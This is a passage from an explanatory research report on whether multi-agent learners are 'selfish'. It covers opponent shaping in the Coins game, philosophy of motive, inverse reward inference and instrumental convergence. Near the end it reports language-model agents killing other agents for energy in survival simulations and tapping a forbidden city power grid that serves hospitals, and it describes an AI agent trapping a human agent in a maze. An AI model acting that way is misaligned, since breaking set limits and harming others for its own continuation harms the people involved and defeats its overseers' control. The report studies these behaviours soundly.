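In Coins, pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners ignored colour. That figure fell to about 60% when each LOLA agent had to estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour instead of reading them directly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the learned policies are simple enough to inspect, LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. Policies in Coins are harder to inspect, but the tit-for-tat result makes strategy a plausible explanation for the coins LOLA agents leave there.

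#### M-FOS and SHAPER

LOLA accounts for only one learning step by the other player. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats each episode as one move in a longer game. A network chooses how the agent will play the next episode, and the other player learns between episodes. Training maximises the M-FOS agent's own total reward over the whole series.

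In Coins, M-FOS scored 44 against an ordinary learner, which scored −25. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored about 4 each, and two M-FOS agents scored about 21 each. During the series against M-FOS, the ordinary learner began to take more coins of its own colour. It was learning only from its own reward, and M-FOS had influenced what it learned, so taking more of these coins is not evidence that it was becoming more considerate.

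Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS into a method called SHAPER, which uses a single network whose memory lasts from one episode to the next. In Coins, SHAPER averaged 4.63 points per episode, while the ordinary learner it played against averaged −3.35.

SHAPER also sometimes left the learner's coins. When each had just taken one of the learner's coins, SHAPER next took a coin of its own colour about a quarter of the time. Khan and colleagues interpret this as an occasional reward for the learner, which would probably start taking everything if SHAPER never cooperated. On that reading, SHAPER left some of the learner's coins so that it could keep taking others.

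An agent that maximises its own return doesn't always exploit its partner. In the same experiments, a version of M-FOS trained with an evolutionary method averaged 3.13 points, and its partner averaged 2.27. Both scored higher than they would have if both had ignored colour.

#### DUOS

In 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), in which the learning rule is itself a trained network. The network uses the agent's own experience to update the agent's policy, without access to the opponent's policy, parameters or rewards. Training adjusts the rule to maximise the agent's return over a long series of matches.

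In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS made an ordinary learner much more cooperative. By the end of 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When DUOS instead played its final policy unchanged in every match, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its play from match to match.

DUOS had no such effect in Coins. It came third of five methods in a tournament, averaging 0.048 points per step, behind SHAPER with 0.334 and M-FOS with 0.194. Coins has too many states for the rule that DUOS uses in the smaller games, so Lee and colleagues gave it a simpler one that could only multiply an ordinary learning step by a number between −1 and 1. After training, the multipliers were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS learned almost exactly as an ordinary learner would. The researchers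 think the simpler rule probably prevented shaping.

They also trained a version of DUOS only against copies of itself. In Coins, its agents scored near zero at first but overtook a self-play version of M-FOS after ten episodes. Over all 16 episodes, the two methods scored about the same, with 0.075 points per step for DUOS and 0.073 for M-FOS.

These similar scores came from different objectives. When DUOS trains against a copy of itself, each copy gets credit for the average of both players' returns. This is close to training on a summed reward, so the copies' cooperation does not come purely from self-interest. M-FOS agents, by contrast, each maximise their own return even in self-play.

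In the tournament, SHAPER scored highest against other methods and lowest against a copy of itself. This would make sense if SHAPER had learned to exploit ordinary learners, because a copy of SHAPER is not one.

### Too slow to take

An agent trained against a skilled opponent may also take few coins because it has not learned to collect them. Khan and colleagues found this when they put new learners with agents that had trained for a long time. The trained agents collected most of the coins before the learners could reach them, so the learners had few rewards to learn from. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw a milder form of the problem in their teaching experiment. New agents paired with a fully trained selfish teacher eventually learned to take coins, but slowly, because the teacher was so quick.

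Khan and colleagues checked for this by counting coins. They considered a learner competent if it collected about as many as an agent that had trained beside a stationary opponent. When they replaced the learners' fixed view of the board with one centred on each learner, the learners collected roughly as many coins as their trained opponents. The change probably helped because a coin two squares to the left now looked the same wherever the learner stood. It did not alter the rewards or add information about the other player's losses, so the learners had been collecting few coins because they lacked skill.

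The same check matters for the shaping results, since an agent could beat a learner simply by taking the coins before it could. The researchers trained an ordinary agent fully, fixed its policy and matched it with new learners. This agent averaged 0.70 points per episode, compared with SHAPER's 4.63, so ordinary skill explains little of SHAPER's advantage.

An unskilled agent can do as little harm as a restrained one. The three Reds in this invented example play games of the same length:

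| Red | Red coins taken | Blue coins taken | Share in own colour | Total taken | Penalties to Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, usually leaves blue coins | 36 | 4 | 90% | 40 | −8 |
| Skilled, ignores colour | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 | −40 |
| Unskilled, ignores colour | 4 | 4 | 50% | 8 | −8 |

Blue loses the same number of points to the first Red as to the third. The share of own-colour coins distinguishes the two Reds here, but it is unreliable when an agent collects few coins. An agent that ignores colour will collect only its own colour one time in eight if it picks up three coins, and about one time in a billion if it picks up thirty.

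The other player's behaviour can also produce a high share. Suppose Blue is quick and collects only blue coins. By the time Red reaches a coin, most of those left are red. Red will then have a high share of own-colour coins even if it ignores colour.

If Red cannot reach a blue coin in time to collect it, Red has not left that coin for Blue. The share and the total together can rule out some cases of incompetence, but an observer also needs to know how many blue coins Red could have reached.

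### A preference for one colour

A competent agent that faces no threat may still leave coins out of habit. Suppose a designer trains Red alone on a board where red coins are worth 1 and blue coins are worth nothing, then stops the training and puts Red into Coins with Blue. Red walks past every blue coin from the first step, and it would do the same if Blue were not there.

In ordinary Coins, a player can develop a colour preference during play. Khan and colleagues think SHAPER gains its advantage by first influencing the learner to prefer coins of the learner's own colour, then taking more of those coins while the learner continues to leave SHAPER's. They infer this from how often different combinations of the two players' most recent pickups occurred.

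This preference persisted when Khan and colleagues let the learner keep training for 5,000 episodes. SHAPER averaged 5.21 points and the learner −4.84, which is worse than before. The learner's reward still didn't include SHAPER's welfare. But if Khan and colleagues are right that SHAPER had to reward the preference now and then, it wasn't purely a habit either.

An agent with a fixed policy can keep leaving coins even when its partner takes everything. The agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained on the summed reward had no memory and did not change after training, so they could not respond to a partner's earlier behaviour. An agent that weighed both rewards equally at every step might also keep leaving coins, since retaliating would add 1 to its own reward and subtract 2 from its partner's. Leaving coins therefore doesn't show whether an agent weighs both rewards as it plays or follows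 a preference it learned in training.

### When retaliation is no longer possible

Reliable restraint is arguably valuable whatever produces it. Red's reasons for leaving a coin don't affect Blue's score, so a designer choosing a partner for Blue might care only about how often Red takes Blue's coins.

Restraint can be reliable under some changes and not others. Suppose the penalty to Blue when Red takes a blue coin falls from 2 to 1. A Red that gives Blue's reward a weight of 0.6 now gains by taking the coin, at least on that step, because its own reward of 1 exceeds the weighted penalty of 0.6. A Red with a habit of avoiding blue coins still leaves them, so under this change the habit protects Blue better than concern does.

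If Red leaves coins for strategic reasons, removing the threat of punishment is the change that matters. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's teaching experiment, some learners trained with a teacher that always cooperated and never punished them. They learned to take its coins, while learners with the same reward and learning method cooperated with a tit-for-tat teacher. These were separate agents that learned from scratch, so the result shows what training on an agent's own reward leads to without punishment, but not how soon an agent that had already learned to cooperate would stop.

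The threat can also disappear near the end of a game. By the earlier estimate, Blue needs about eight steps of selfish play to cancel Red's gain from one coin, so a self-interested Red that knew fewer than eight steps remained could take a blue coin and still gain overall. Lerer and Peysakhovich's training games ended at random, with a 0.2% chance after each step, so no agent could know when the end was near.

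Khan and colleagues tested a change of this kind partway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After two episodes, the partner stopped learning, so it could no longer respond to exploitation by cooperating less. SHAPER switched to exploiting the partner if its final policy was cooperative, and defected if that policy was to defect. SHAPER averaged −0.8 per round and its partner averaged −2.0, compared with −1 each for mutual cooperation.

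An older shaping method, the Good Shepherd, kept playing as though it could still influence what its partner learned, because it uses a fixed policy with no memory of earlier episodes. An agent that behaves the same way once retaliation becomes impossible may therefore do so only because it cannot detect the change.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat also shows restraint towards a partner that never retaliates. Against an agent that always cooperated, it averaged 69 points, whereas an agent that took every coin would have averaged 109. It is programmed to cooperate until the partner's debit passes the threshold, regardless of whether the partner could punish it. Such a partner can therefore rely on it to leave coins, as long as the partner doesn't begin to take too much.

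## Does taking another agent's reward show a selfish motive?

Taking another agent's coin does not by itself show a selfish motive, though it looks easier to interpret than leaving the coin. A selfish Red would take Blue's coin, gaining a point while Blue loses two. But agents sometimes do the same when their objectives contain nothing selfish, and experimenters have observed this in agents whose objectives they wrote themselves.

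### An objective of one's own

One objection is that the inference is circular. If a designer trains Red on Red's own points and then finds that Red takes Blue's coins, the designer has only found what the training put in. This is partly right, but agents trained on their own reward in Gathering weren't always aggressive, so there is still something to learn about behaviour. The problem is the argument that often follows, that Red is selfish because it maximises its own reward.

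Philosophers have long discussed an argument of this form about people. Psychological egoism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, examines a common argument for it, which starts from the fact that all my motives are mine. He separates two statements:

- Every voluntary action comes from a motive of the agent's own.
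- Every voluntary action comes from a selfish motive.

It is true by definition that a person's voluntary acts come from their own motives, so this cannot support the factual claim that people ultimately want only their own benefit. For Feinberg, whether a motive is selfish depends on "what it aims at", wherever it came from.

Every agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to accumulate a number that it receives. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents on the sum of both players' points, and these agents left each other's coins alone and averaged 68. If maximising its own training signal were enough to make an agent selfish, these agents would be just as selfish as the ones that took everything, even though their signal also counted the other player's points.

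Feinberg's point about origins also weakens the circularity objection, because a motive can be selfish even if somebody else put it there. If a designer set out to build an agent that cared only about its own points, and succeeded, the agent would have a selfish motive. So the objection shows that the designer learns little from seeing Red take the reward, but Red could still have a selfish motive.

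Feinberg retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud, then insists that he did it selfishly, for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that the rescue could hardly have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the piglets. This reply only partly carries over to Coins. A Red trained on the sum of both players' points gets a higher reward when Blue gains because the designer defined the reward that way, whether or not anything in Red's network keeps track of Blue. We can reject the claim that such a Red must be selfish without concluding that it cares about Blue.

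In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) makes a related complaint about his own field. Economic models can count anyone whose choices are consistent as maximising their own utility, which then sounds like self-interest. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and finds nothing in it beyond internal consistency. A Red that leaves every blue coin is as consistent as a Red that takes every one, so by this standard both are egoists. Sen also objects to economists using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, judgement of what should be done and actual choices. People can easily do the same with a reward function, treating a signal used to train the agent as a record of what is good for the agent, what it wants and why it moved.

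The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* points out that acting for one's own welfare is not always selfish either. When Red takes a red coin, it gains a point at no penalty to Blue. Some motives for harming others are also not selfish. Feinberg groups malice with benevolence because either can lead people to sacrifice their own interests. By that reasoning, it would be wrong to call a spiteful Red selfish.

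### Names for parts of a program

The vocabulary of these experiments makes it easier to infer a selfish motive. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer calls part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and readers, including the programmer, come to believe that it does what the name suggests. McDermott suggested giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone still believed this.

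The "selfishness parameter" of Empathic DQN could be given a neutral label, such as G0034, without losing anything Bussmann and colleagues measured. With G0034 set at 1, the robot took most of the batteries, and at 0.25, it took fewer than the human. Similarly, Gemp and colleagues plot the logarithm of the weight on an agent's own reward divided by the weight on the other's. In the run they show, each agent starts with a weight of 0.9 on its own reward and 0.1 on the other's, so the plotted number starts at about 2.2. They describe a later rise as a spike "towards selfish".

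These names are less misleading than UNDERSTAND, because each number has an exact definition and sets how much the other agent's reward counts in training. They become wishful when a reader applies them to the trained network, because a network trained with zero weight on Blue's reward need not contain anything that corresponds to disregard for Blue.

Not everyone was as strict as McDermott. A year later, Simon observed in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* that artificial intelligence had borrowed freely from psychology since its beginnings, and probably used words like "thinking" more freely than experimental psychologists did. Psychologists' suspicion of such words came from behaviourism, the school that had tried to explain behaviour without referring to mental states.

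### One policy, many objectives

Suppose an observer has only Red's policy, which is to take every coin it can reach. Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique that the Sympathy agent used, is meant for inferring rewards from a policy like this. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and finds that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is then equally good.

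For example, suppose that in Coins one coin lies on the board at a time and Blue will collect any coin that Red leaves. Compared with leaving the coin, taking a red one makes Red 3 points better off and Blue 1 point worse off. Taking a blue one makes Red 1 point better off and Blue 3 points worse off. The table shows how much better taking is than leaving under five possible objectives.

| What Red's objective counts | Advantage of taking a red coin | Advantage of taking a blue coin |
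|---|---|---|
| Its own points only (greed) | 3 | 1 |
| Its own points, plus 0.3 of Blue's | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Blue's losses only (spite) | 1 | 3 |
| Each coin it steps on, whatever the scores | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing (indifference to every outcome) | 0 | 0 |

Taking every coin is the best policy under the first four objectives, and as good as any other policy under the last. The spiteful Red doesn't value its own points, but it still takes red coins because each one would have given Blue a point.

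Ng and Russell suggested heuristics for choosing among the candidate reward functions, such as preferring the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere. But if the two colours are equally common, greed and spite tie, because the margins for the two colours are 3 and 1 under greed and 1 and 3 under spite.

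#### When the observer cannot assume competence

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were thinking of people, who make systematic mistakes, but the argument is general. They represent an agent as a pair: a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits an observed policy π if

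*p*(R) = π

Any policy π is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could output π whatever the reward is. So if we know nothing about how well Red pursues its goals, we can't use its policy to rule out any goals.

The usual response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

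1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy.
2. Some odd pairs take very little to build once the policy is known. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
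3. These odd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. If a pair (*p*, R) fits, then so does the pair (−*p*, −R), in which the agent has the opposite reward function and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. This pair is hardly any longer, since it adds only two minus signs.

The first pair in step 2 describes a Red with a fixed habit and no preferences. Step 4 reverses both parts of the spiteful Red from the table. The resulting Red wants Blue to score as many points as possible but always picks the worst available action for that purpose, so it takes every coin.

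The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived language any chosen pair of planner and reward function could have the shortest program. It also assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the agent for longer would not help. Some of the ambiguity in Ng and Russell's setting goes away when an observer can watch an optimal agent in other environments. The ambiguity here may remain, because the planner could make different errors in each environment.

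People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Almost everyone would rightly dismiss the idea that Red means well and gets everything wrong, but doing so relies on an assumption of this kind.

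For a trained agent, the observer also has the training code, which the theorem leaves out. If the code trains Red to get more points, Red is very unlikely to work consistently against its own reward. But the same training could produce either greed or a habit of walking to the nearest coin, so the code is much less useful for telling those two apart. The code also supports the assumption that Red is competent only if the training worked.

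### A loss that the agent cannot see

Red might give Blue's losses plenty of weight and still take the coin because it has no idea that there is a loss. If *w* is the weight on Blue's reward and *L̂* is the loss that Red expects to cause, Red takes a coin worth 1 to it when

*w* × *L̂* < 1

With the correct value, *L̂* = 2, the threshold is the familiar 1/2. With *L̂* = 0, Red takes the coin at any weight. In Coins, an agent typically sees the positions of the players and coins. Blue's penalty appears only in Blue's reward, not on the board, so if Red trains only on its own reward, it could learn of the penalty only indirectly, from how Blue behaves later.

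A different coin game shows how an agent's ignorance of its partner's goal can look like a lack of interest in it. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) put two agents on an eight-by-eight board with 12 coins, four in each of three colours. Each agent had a colour as its goal and did not know its partner's. The game ended after each agent had made ten moves, and both received the same reward. They could earn more by collecting coins in both goal colours than by each collecting only its own.

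Agents that had to work out their partner's goal without a dedicated model of it learned to use their own colour but never their partner's. Agents that were told their partner's colour learned to use both, with the same reward. Someone who watched only the uninformed agents could have concluded that they cared only about their own goals, even though their reward also depended on their partner's.

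In ordinary use, "selfish" describes someone who knew their action would cause another person a loss, or could easily have found out, and went ahead. Defining a selfish motive as giving another's welfare no weight would be too broad, because it would cover a falling rock as well as an agent that has never represented the other's welfare. Someone who eats the last biscuit without knowing that anyone else is in the house has not been selfish, though someone who deliberately avoids asking might be. Most Coins agents are closer to the person who didn't know, since the game gives them no way of asking.

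### Agents that fail to learn what pays

An agent can also act against another's interests when doing so is bad for the agent itself. This happens in the Manitokan task, a gridworld from *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025). The task is named after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

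Two agents each have a locked door, and there is one key. An agent that opens its own door receives 0.5. If both doors are open, each agent receives another 1.0 and the episode ends. The agent that finds the key first has to put it down after using it so that the other agent can open its door.

| After opening its door, the first agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
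| Keeps the key | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drops the key, and the second agent uses it | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent gains nothing by keeping the key once the door is open. The second agent sees only the nine squares around its position, and when it finds the key on the floor, it cannot tell whether anyone has held the key before. This is why Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift.

The agents learned with nine different methods, several of them designed for teams, and every agent had some memory. With every method, trained agents got both doors open less often than agents moving at random. With some methods, the agents stopped dropping the key, and many of these agents also failed to open their own doors reliably. With two others, the agents learned to fetch the key and open their own doors, but then hardly ever dropped the key.

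Those last agents kept the key because they had failed to learn, rather than out of selfishness. Their behaviour looks selfish, or worse, because each has used the key, no longer needs it, and keeps it from the agent that does. But keeping the key reduces the holder's own reward by 1.0, so an agent that cared only about its own reward, and knew how the game worked, would have dropped it.

Dropping the key for the other agent is hard to learn because the extra reward arrives long after the drop, and only if the other agent has already learned to use the key. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door may get nothing, so training can discourage dropping the key in general.

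The researchers then changed what the agents could observe. Telling them whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference. But when agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward, were also told which action they had just taken, they began to pass on the key far more often than random agents. Agents trained with the other methods still failed. The added information let agents remember, when the reward arrived, that they had dropped the key. The rewards were the same throughout, so the sharing did not come from a less selfish objective.

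Success still varied widely between runs. In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by correcting the learning rule to account for how the group reward depends on a changing policy. Agents trained with PPO never learned to share, even when they could see their last action, and the researchers have not fully explained why.

Both versions describe hidden gifts as "undeclared altruistic acts". This description is as doubtful as calling the agents that hold the key selfish. An agent that drops the key gains a reward of 1.0 if its partner uses it, so self-interest alone could explain why it drops the key.

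#### Coins with a shared reward

The same kind of failure occurs in Coins. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, running each method five times. Agents trained with Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG collected coins of any colour and had a combined score of zero. LOLA-DiCE, a later form of LOLA, learned so slowly that its agents were not cooperating after 200 rounds of training. PPO agents learned to cooperate quickly.

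Since taking every coin earns nothing on average, these agents were doing badly by their own objective. (The score alone doesn't prove that they were greedy. Two agents that wandered about at random, or never touched a coin, would also average zero. Yu and colleagues say that they learned to collect both colours.)

Yu and colleagues explain that Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG normally train first on a set of other agents. This task had no such set, which reduced both to a plain policy-gradient method. Lu and colleagues later took the result as a reason to omit Meta-MAPG and LOLA-DiCE from their tests on Coins, since neither had achieved significant results even with a fully cooperative reward. Zhou and colleagues did the same.

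Red is a direct counterexample, because it took Blue's coins even though the designers gave Blue's reward full weight. This result is not typical, since the summed-reward agents of Lerer and Peysakhovich and of Guo and colleagues did learn to leave the other agent's coins. An observer who knows that an agent has trained successfully can largely rule out failed training as the explanation, but one who has only a recording of an unfamiliar agent cannot.

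### Unrelated goals in a narrow maze

Agents can also get in each other's way when they are pursuing different rewards. In Coins, for example, Red may take a blue coin only because it lies on the shortest path to a red one.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, study a more general form of this with a measure that they call POWER. It estimates how useful a position is to an agent whose goal could be almost anything:

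POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over many goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the positions of both agents on the board, V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward at s, and γ is the discount factor. Each goal is a random reward function. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the later rewards, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

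One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI. H first learns the best policy for each of its goals without a trained A on the board, and the researchers then fix those policies. A learns the best policy for each of its own goals against the fixed H, so only A can adapt to the other agent. The two agents' goals are statistically independent.

In a maze of 31 squares, positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. When the agents gave later rewards nearly full value (γ = 0.99) and could share a square, the correlation between their POWER values was about −0.32. When they could not share a square, so that one could block the other, the correlation fell to about −0.45, and A's best positions became those from which it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. This presumably helps A by keeping H off the squares that A wants to use.

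The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked. A's advantage from blocking appeared quite suddenly once γ passed roughly 0.9. But for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the ban on sharing reduced the conflict from −0.54 to −0.45, because both did better by keeping apart.

POWER measures how valuable a position is across many goals. A high value means that A would benefit from being able to trap H, but POWER doesn't measure how often A does so. A's goals don't refer to H at all, though an observer who saw A shut H in the corridor might naturally mistake this for hostility, or at least selfishness.

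Feinberg's distinction matters here because whether A would be selfish depends on what its reward stands for. A gives H's reward no weight, but A's goals are only numbers attached to squares, and nothing makes those numbers A's welfare in the ordinary sense. A clear corridor would also help a robot taking medicine to a patient at the far end of the maze. If the robot trapped H to clear the corridor, we might call it ruthless, but it would be trying to help the patient.

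### The case for calling it selfish anyway

These objections set a high standard for calling an agent selfish. We cannot directly observe other people's motives either, and most of us call someone selfish on much less evidence than a full account of their objectives. There are at least three ways to defend using the word for Red.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that there is no further fact about motives for the objections to appeal to. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. In his view, if this stance reliably predicts what a system does, the system has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He applies this to chess computers and, in a minimal way, even to thermostats.

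Taking the intentional stance also removes some of the underdetermination, because it means assuming that the agent is rational. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It rules out the explanation that Red means well but always chooses the worst action.

Whether the stance supports calling an agent selfish depends on how well it predicts the agent's behavior. It predicts well in Lerer and Peysakhovich's teaching experiment. If the learners want points for themselves, we would expect them to take coins from a teacher that never retaliates and leave the coins of one that does, and they did both. It predicts poorly in the Manitokan task, where the same assumption implies that agents will drop the key. In a single game of Coins, the rule "Red walks to the nearest coin" predicts Red's moves just as well without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett's view therefore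 allows for selfish agents in gridworlds, but an observer would have to see an agent in more than one situation to identify it as selfish.

Another defence is that "selfish" names a disposition. Calling a glass fragile means that it would break if dropped, whatever the molecular explanation. Perhaps calling Red selfish only means that it would take what it could at others' expense in a wide range of circumstances. On this reading, the own-reward agents that scored 109 against a cooperative partner were selfish, and we can say so without examining their networks.

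Using "selfish" to mean disposed to take the other player's coins is reasonable, and close to what this report calls selfish behaviour. Taking one blue coin isn't enough to show that disposition, just as one broken glass doesn't show that the glass was fragile, because it may have been hit with a hammer. The definition also leaves open which circumstances count. An agent might take coins only until it learns that the other player is losing points. It is then disposed to take coins when it doesn't know about the harm, but most people would want to know what it does after finding out before they called it selfish.

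The third defence is that motive doesn't matter much. Blue loses 2 points whether Red is greedy, spiteful, ignorant or badly trained, and would keep losing points if nobody acted until Red's motive was proven.

An observer can prevent the harm without knowing why Red caused it, by keeping the two agents apart, but how to repair Red depends on the cause. The agents in the Manitokan task already received a reward for sharing the key, but some of them also needed a record of their own last action. Memory was not enough for Lerer and Peysakhovich's own-reward agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperated reliably only when the payoffs were changed.

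## What do language models do when a reward is contested?

Most of the agents described so far began with no knowledge of their game and learned it from numerical rewards. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, begins with a lot of knowledge. Its training text includes stories about starving people, economics textbooks and probably many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter explains the rules, describes the board in text at each step, and reads the model's move from its reply, which often includes a reason for the move.

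Most of these experiments don't train the model while it plays. In Coins, by contrast, the points Red received changed Red's network. When a prompt states that an agent has 20 units of energy, the number is only text in the model's input, and the network stays the same throughout the game. A model that takes another agent's energy is therefore acting on habits from earlier training, on something in the prompt, or on both, so it matters whether the prompt gave the agent a goal.

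### Sharing energy or attacking for it

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models on a 30-by-30 board modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents that gather food. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it dies if it runs out. It gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy.

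The prompt did not give the agents a goal of surviving, but it described a situation in which characters in almost any human story would try to stay alive. An agent without energy would "die", and agents could "attack and kill" each other for energy. Milder wording for the attack made little difference in preliminary trials.

Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other at the start could give it about 20 more. Sharing only moved energy from one agent to the other. They tested eight models with the default prompt, then again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the default prompt and in 16.7% with the added sentence.

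The researchers give percentages without the number of trials, but there were almost certainly six for each model and prompt. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, and the standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. For example, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.83 acts of sharing per trial with a standard deviation of 6.94, which exactly matches 17 acts in one trial and none in the other five. The table converts the percentages to trials out of six.

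| Model | Attacked, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, default | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

#### What six trials can support

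If the added sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, its six attacks in twelve trials would still split this unevenly between trials with and without the sentence about 8% of the time. An effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak, especially because this is the largest gap among eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed in the same direction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change.

The zeros are also uncertain, because each comes from only six trials. A model that attacked in 30% of such situations would have a 12% chance of not attacking in six trials, and the usual 95% confidence interval for zero attacks in six trials extends up to 46%. But five models never attacked with either prompt, in 60 trials altogether, so their average attack rate was probably below about 6%.

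The evidence that the models differ is stronger than the evidence that the prompt matters. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally likely to attack, a split of five attacks to none, in either direction, would occur about 1.5% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so these counts are a poor guide to newer models.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when they added a sentence telling the model it was only playing a game. But a model that simply continues a text in its genre could behave the same way. The default prompt reads like the opening of a survival story, and the added sentence changes the genre.

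Another of their experiments is hard to explain by a single survival instinct. The prompt told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and warned that the poison would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its two-agent trials, entered the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had usually given energy away, entered it only a third of the time. If one instinct explained both results, the models that killed to survive should have avoided the poison. The samples are small here too, and an explicit instruction may override a survival instinct.

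### Prompts that supply the motive

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), the prompt gives each agent the primary goal of surviving "by maintaining your personal power". Four copies of one model lose 1 unit of power per turn and have to last 13 turns. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery. The battery is the contested resource, because each unit drawn leaves one fewer for the others. They can also tap a city power grid for 10 units, but the prompt forbids this and explains that the grid supplies hospitals and homes.

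An agent needs 12.5 units to survive the game. In the scarcest of three settings, each agent starts with 10 and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. In the other two settings, each agent starts with 15 or 30 and doesn't need the battery.

The researchers ran each of eleven models ten times per setting. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. In the scarcest setting, the four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 31.3 times per game, out of a combined 52 turns. In the richest setting, where every agent already had more than twice the power it needed, they still tapped it 19.7 times per game.

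So the goal of surviving can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the model treated "maintaining your personal power" as a separate goal and kept adding to its supply. Every prompt warned of the harm, whereas a Coins agent may have no information about the harm it causes. Tapping the grid harmed the people who depended on it, but left more in the battery for the other agents.

The agents almost never gave each other power, which Mohammadi and Yavari describe as a fundamental limitation of current models. The experiment's design makes that claim hard to judge. In two of the three settings, nobody needed help. Both agents had to be at the same table to transfer power, and travelling there took a whole turn. The prompt also included a warning that agents would lose power every turn they talked.

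Mohammadi and Yavari then changed the text without changing the payoffs. After each use of the grid, the program added a statement that the agent felt strong guilt and an urge to put things right. In the scarcest setting, Qwen's average fell from 31.3 uses to 6.9. A prompt that described the same feelings in advance lowered it only to 20.8, and some agents given that prompt planned to use the grid first and make up for it later.

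#### Agents told to be selfish

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) assigns each agent a moral character. Some agents care only about themselves, while others care about their relatives, those who reciprocate, or everyone. The agents, mostly run by GPT-5-mini, live as hunter-gatherers who can hunt together, share health points, rob or fight. Before acting, each agent checks that its plan fits its character.

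In four runs with scarce food, where agents could see each other's characters, the researchers saw a few killings. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that these were competitors who would never help them, and agents that cared only about relatives attacked selfish ones preemptively. In three of the four runs, no selfish agents survived to the end.

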